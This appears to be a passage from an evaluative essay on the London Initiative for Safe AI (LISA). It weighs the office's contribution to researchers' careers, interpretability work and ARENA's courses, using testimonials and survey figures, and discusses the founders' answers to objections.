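The papers are better evidence for LISA's forerunner, an office in Moorgate that housed MATS participants. Hoagy Cunningham described working there in LISA's *Testimonials Individual Researchers*, which dates from around the end of 2023. He had started his first independent research project in the British Library, where he hardly spoke to anyone. He began using the Moorgate office in about April 2023, and conversations there got him thinking about how neural networks store more features than they have neurons. He emailed his thoughts to another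 researcher, who put him in touch with Lee Sharkey of Apollo. Sharkey had already made progress on the idea but had no time to follow it up, so Cunningham took it on and Sharkey became his mentor at MATS.

Cunningham's account is the best evidence that a shared office can change what someone works on. It is less clear how much that change affected the field. Anthropic published its own study of sparse autoencoders, *Towards Monosemanticity*, in October 2023, so the method would probably have caught on anyway, though Cunningham says the study cited his team's earlier posts heavily. By 2026 there was enough research on the method for a critical survey, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, which cites attempts to detect a model's false statements and to make a model forget a concept.

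### Research since the opening

There seems to be no public list of papers written at LISA since 2023. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) thanks LISA and Constellation for audience comments at talks. It also thanks AISI for access to a supercomputer and says the work would not have been possible without it. LISA's help was smaller than AISI's but still useful, and it went to a project whose fiscal sponsor is in Cambridge. Authors don't always thank the office they worked in, so acknowledgements probably miss much of LISA's contribution.

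LISA also said that its residents had helped to develop six lines of research through the MATS extension. These included sparse autoencoders and developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms inside a network during training. Again, MATS may deserve most of the credit, because it chose the researchers and found them mentors.

Sohaib Imran of Lancaster University told LISA that, by his estimate, working there had made him nearly 50% more productive. Under LISA's early budgets, a gain of 10 to 19% would have been enough for a place at the office to pay for itself. Imran said he had long struggled with productivity and worked best around colleagues, so the office may have helped him more than most. An anonymous MATS scholar found the office better than working at home or at LEAH, another shared office in London, but complained that high fees kept many people away.

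These are personal impressions, and people who tried the office and went back to working at home were unlikely to write a testimonial.

### Jobs and new organisations

LISA has said that residents went on to jobs at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, AISI and universities, but it has not said how many. Two of them, Cunningham and Callum McDougall, prepared for Anthropic interviews together in the office, and both received offers.

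McDougall told LISA he was confident that he would not have got his without the office and the people in it. Cunningham thought it very unlikely that he would have been in the same position. He put his chance of getting into MATS without the office at about 50%, and expected that he would have needed perhaps another six months of independent research before getting a job. On that estimate, the office may have brought his career forward by half a year, which is a useful benefit but a smaller one than making a career in AI safety possible.

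Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who supervised McDougall and Conmy at MATS, told LISA that they had done "fantastic work" while using the office and that he was glad it had existed to host them. He also co-authored the paper he was praising. His testimonial is good evidence that capable people worked at LISA, but he did not say that the office had improved their paper.

LISA admits researchers who already have a good record, and such researchers often find good jobs wherever they work, so it is hard to tell how much LISA helped them get their later jobs.

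There is less evidence that LISA has helped to create organisations. Apollo, Leap Labs and BlueDot were already operating when the centre opened. In a call for applicants to its seventh round, ARENA said that some alumni had started AI safety organisations, but did not name them or say whether LISA had helped. Catalyze Impact, which helps founders directly, would be a better source of evidence.

### ARENA's surveys

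The most detailed figures on people who have worked at LISA come from ARENA, which surveys its participants before and after the course. ARENA held two rounds at LISA in 2026. It surveyed all 29 participants in the January and February round and all 26 who finished the May and June round, which a 27th person left partway through.

| Result | January–February 2026 | May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants surveyed | 29 | 26 |
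| Value of being at LISA, out of 10 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| Interpretability skill, before and after | 3.7 to 7.0 | 3.7 to 6.4 |
| Reinforcement learning skill, before and after | 4.0 to 7.0 | 3.0 to 6.0 |
| Skill in evaluating language models, before and after | 4.5 to 7.9 | 3.7 to 7.3 |
| Confidence that AI safety is the right career, before and after | 8.3 to 8.7 | 7.4 to 8.7 |
| Hiring processes credited to ARENA at LISA | 1 | 2 |

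The participants rated their own skills, but the gains are large, and five weeks of full-time teaching very likely produced some improvement. Those in the later round thought that learning the same material alone would have taken them about 9.6 weeks. One participant said the main benefit was having the structure and motivation to do it at all.

Participants presumably gained most of their skills from ARENA's teachers and exercises, which could work in another building. LISA itself is more likely to have contributed the contacts. When asked for the most valuable thing they had gained, 18 of the 26 mentioned skills and 12 mentioned personal connections in the field. Many said they had learned most about AI safety as a whole over lunch and dinner, when they met researchers and people from other programmes.

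Six of the 26 had confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety by the end of the later round, but all six had received their offers before it began. Another six were being considered for jobs, and two of those applications came about because the applicants were at ARENA and LISA. ARENA counted these two as "counterfactual placements", meaning jobs that people would not otherwise have got, although neither application had yet led to a job. In an earlier report, on its fifth round, ARENA counted eight participants with confirmed offers, including offers to continue their existing work.

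ARENA has no comparison group. About 570 people applied for the later round and 27 started it, so those who got in were already unusually able and keen. Eight of them already worked in AI safety or had recently been on a fellowship. Some of the 26 would have found jobs in the field without the course. ARENA could learn more by following the eight others it selected who could not attend, because they had passed the same tests, although eight is a very small group. To isolate LISA's effect, ARENA would have to hold a round in an ordinary office and compare it with one held at LISA.

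ARENA and LISA also have close ties. McDougall founded ARENA and sat on LISA's advisory board. Fox posted ARENA's reports on its fourth and fifth rounds and advertised the job of LISA chief executive. He also advised ARENA on both 2026 rounds, but his own posts that year were funding calls involving Schmidt Sciences, so he may no longer work for LISA. Joly Scriven, ARENA's operations lead, wrote the latest report. ARENA hopes to keep using LISA's office, so it has little reason to criticize LISA.

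It did report complaints, however. Four participants in the later round said the office had become so congested that they found it hard to concentrate. Others mentioned talks held next to the main working area and delays getting through a new turnstile. The crowding is evidence of demand for the space, but it may also explain LISA's lower score. The score may instead reflect a different group of participants.

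### LISA's place in London

London has become a much larger centre for AI since LISA opened, mostly for reasons that have little to do with LISA. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, AISI grew from dozens to hundreds of staff in about two years. *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference* (Irving, August 2025) describes a new £15 million fund for alignment research and an invitation-only conference in central London. The fund is about five times the total of all known grants to LISA.

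The AI companies are larger still. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI announced in 2026 that the city would become its largest research hub outside the US. OpenAI's King's Cross office is to have room for 544 people, more than four times the 120 researchers LISA budgeted for. Most of them will probably not work on safety, but the companies and AISI can offer salaries and computing power, which are stronger reasons to move to London than desk space at LISA.

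LISA's founders cited the labs and the government as reasons to open in London, so by their own account much of the city's appeal predated LISA. They also expected many members to be short-term visitors or experts already living in Britain. LISA was therefore set up largely to serve people who were already in London, or coming there, for other reasons.

LISA may do more to draw people to London through its training programmes. The May 2026 round of ARENA had participants from India, Argentina, Canada, the US and the EU as well as Britain. They came for ARENA, but the programme needs a place to meet, and participants rated LISA's office very highly. LISA therefore probably makes London a more attractive place to hold such courses. It is harder to say how many participants stay in the city afterwards.

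Adam Gleave of FAR.AI said in a testimonial after visiting LISA that the British AI safety community was growing rapidly and that he thought LISA was helping to speed this growth. Gleave is now one of LISA's trustees. Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation wrote in another testimonial that London needed a shared space open to people from any organisation, and that LISA was the only real candidate he knew of.

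LISA may now have some competition. In 2025 GovAI, a research centre for AI policy, hosted a fellowship cohort in London and tried offering shared working space in a new office there. GovAI's policy focus complements LISA, where most of the researchers seem to be technical, but it also gives policy researchers another place to work.

Constellation and FAR Labs do a similar job in Berkeley. Constellation also runs its own fellowship, called Astra, and FAR Labs belongs to an organisation that does its own research. LISA mostly hosts other people's programmes and research, which makes it cheaper to run but makes its contribution harder to separate from its tenants'.

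### Three objections

LISA's founders replied to three objections that bear on whether the centre makes a difference. One was that AISI made it redundant. They answered that AISI tested models, while LISA did fundamental research. That distinction was reasonable in early 2024, but it no longer holds. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) describes AISI as a national body for research as well as evaluation. According to Irving, AISI's alignment fund was partly meant to bring more experts in theoretical subjects into safety research. One of those subjects was the mathematics of how networks learn, including work by Timaeus, a group that studies developmental interpretability. AISI was therefore supporting research very close to a subject that LISA had said its residents were helping to develop.

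AISI's growth could bring LISA more members, because researchers with a grant but no employer need a desk. But it also weakens one of the original arguments for LISA, that there were too few jobs for newly trained researchers. AISI now has hundreds more jobs than when that argument was made, although some are not in research.

Another objection was that the best researchers would leave for industry. The founders expected this and counted such jobs as successes. Cunningham and McDougall both received offers from Anthropic within months of the opening. Whether such jobs are successes depends on whether safety researchers do more good inside a company building frontier models, where they can study its systems, or outside it, where they are freer to choose their questions and criticise the company.

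Departures also hurt the office, since Cunningham and Conmy were two of the people Miller had found so useful to talk to. But McDougall and Conmy, both by then at Google DeepMind, spoke to ARENA's participants in 2026, and McDougall also helped teach the course. Because the office is near the labs, it can keep in touch with former members in a way that would be difficult in most cities.

The founders also considered that the people and projects they supported might achieve little. LISA expected some ideas to fail, and said this would be a sign that it was supporting a wide enough range. That is sensible for a young field, but it makes it hard to recognise when LISA itself is failing. If both failed and successful projects count in LISA's favour, donors need to know how many there were of each.

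LISA does not appear to have published such figures. In early 2025 it listed impact analyses among the duties of its new chief executive, so it may have produced some for its funders. There also appears to be no independent evaluation of the centre. Open Philanthropy's repeated grants suggest that its staff thought LISA was worth supporting, but they do not measure what the office changed.

An evaluator could start with LISA's applications. LISA must have rejected some researchers who were nearly as good as those it admitted, and some of those it accepted must have been unable to come. Comparing these people's publications and jobs two years later with those of LISA's members would give a rough estimate of the office's effect. The comparison would cost little compared with running the office for a year.
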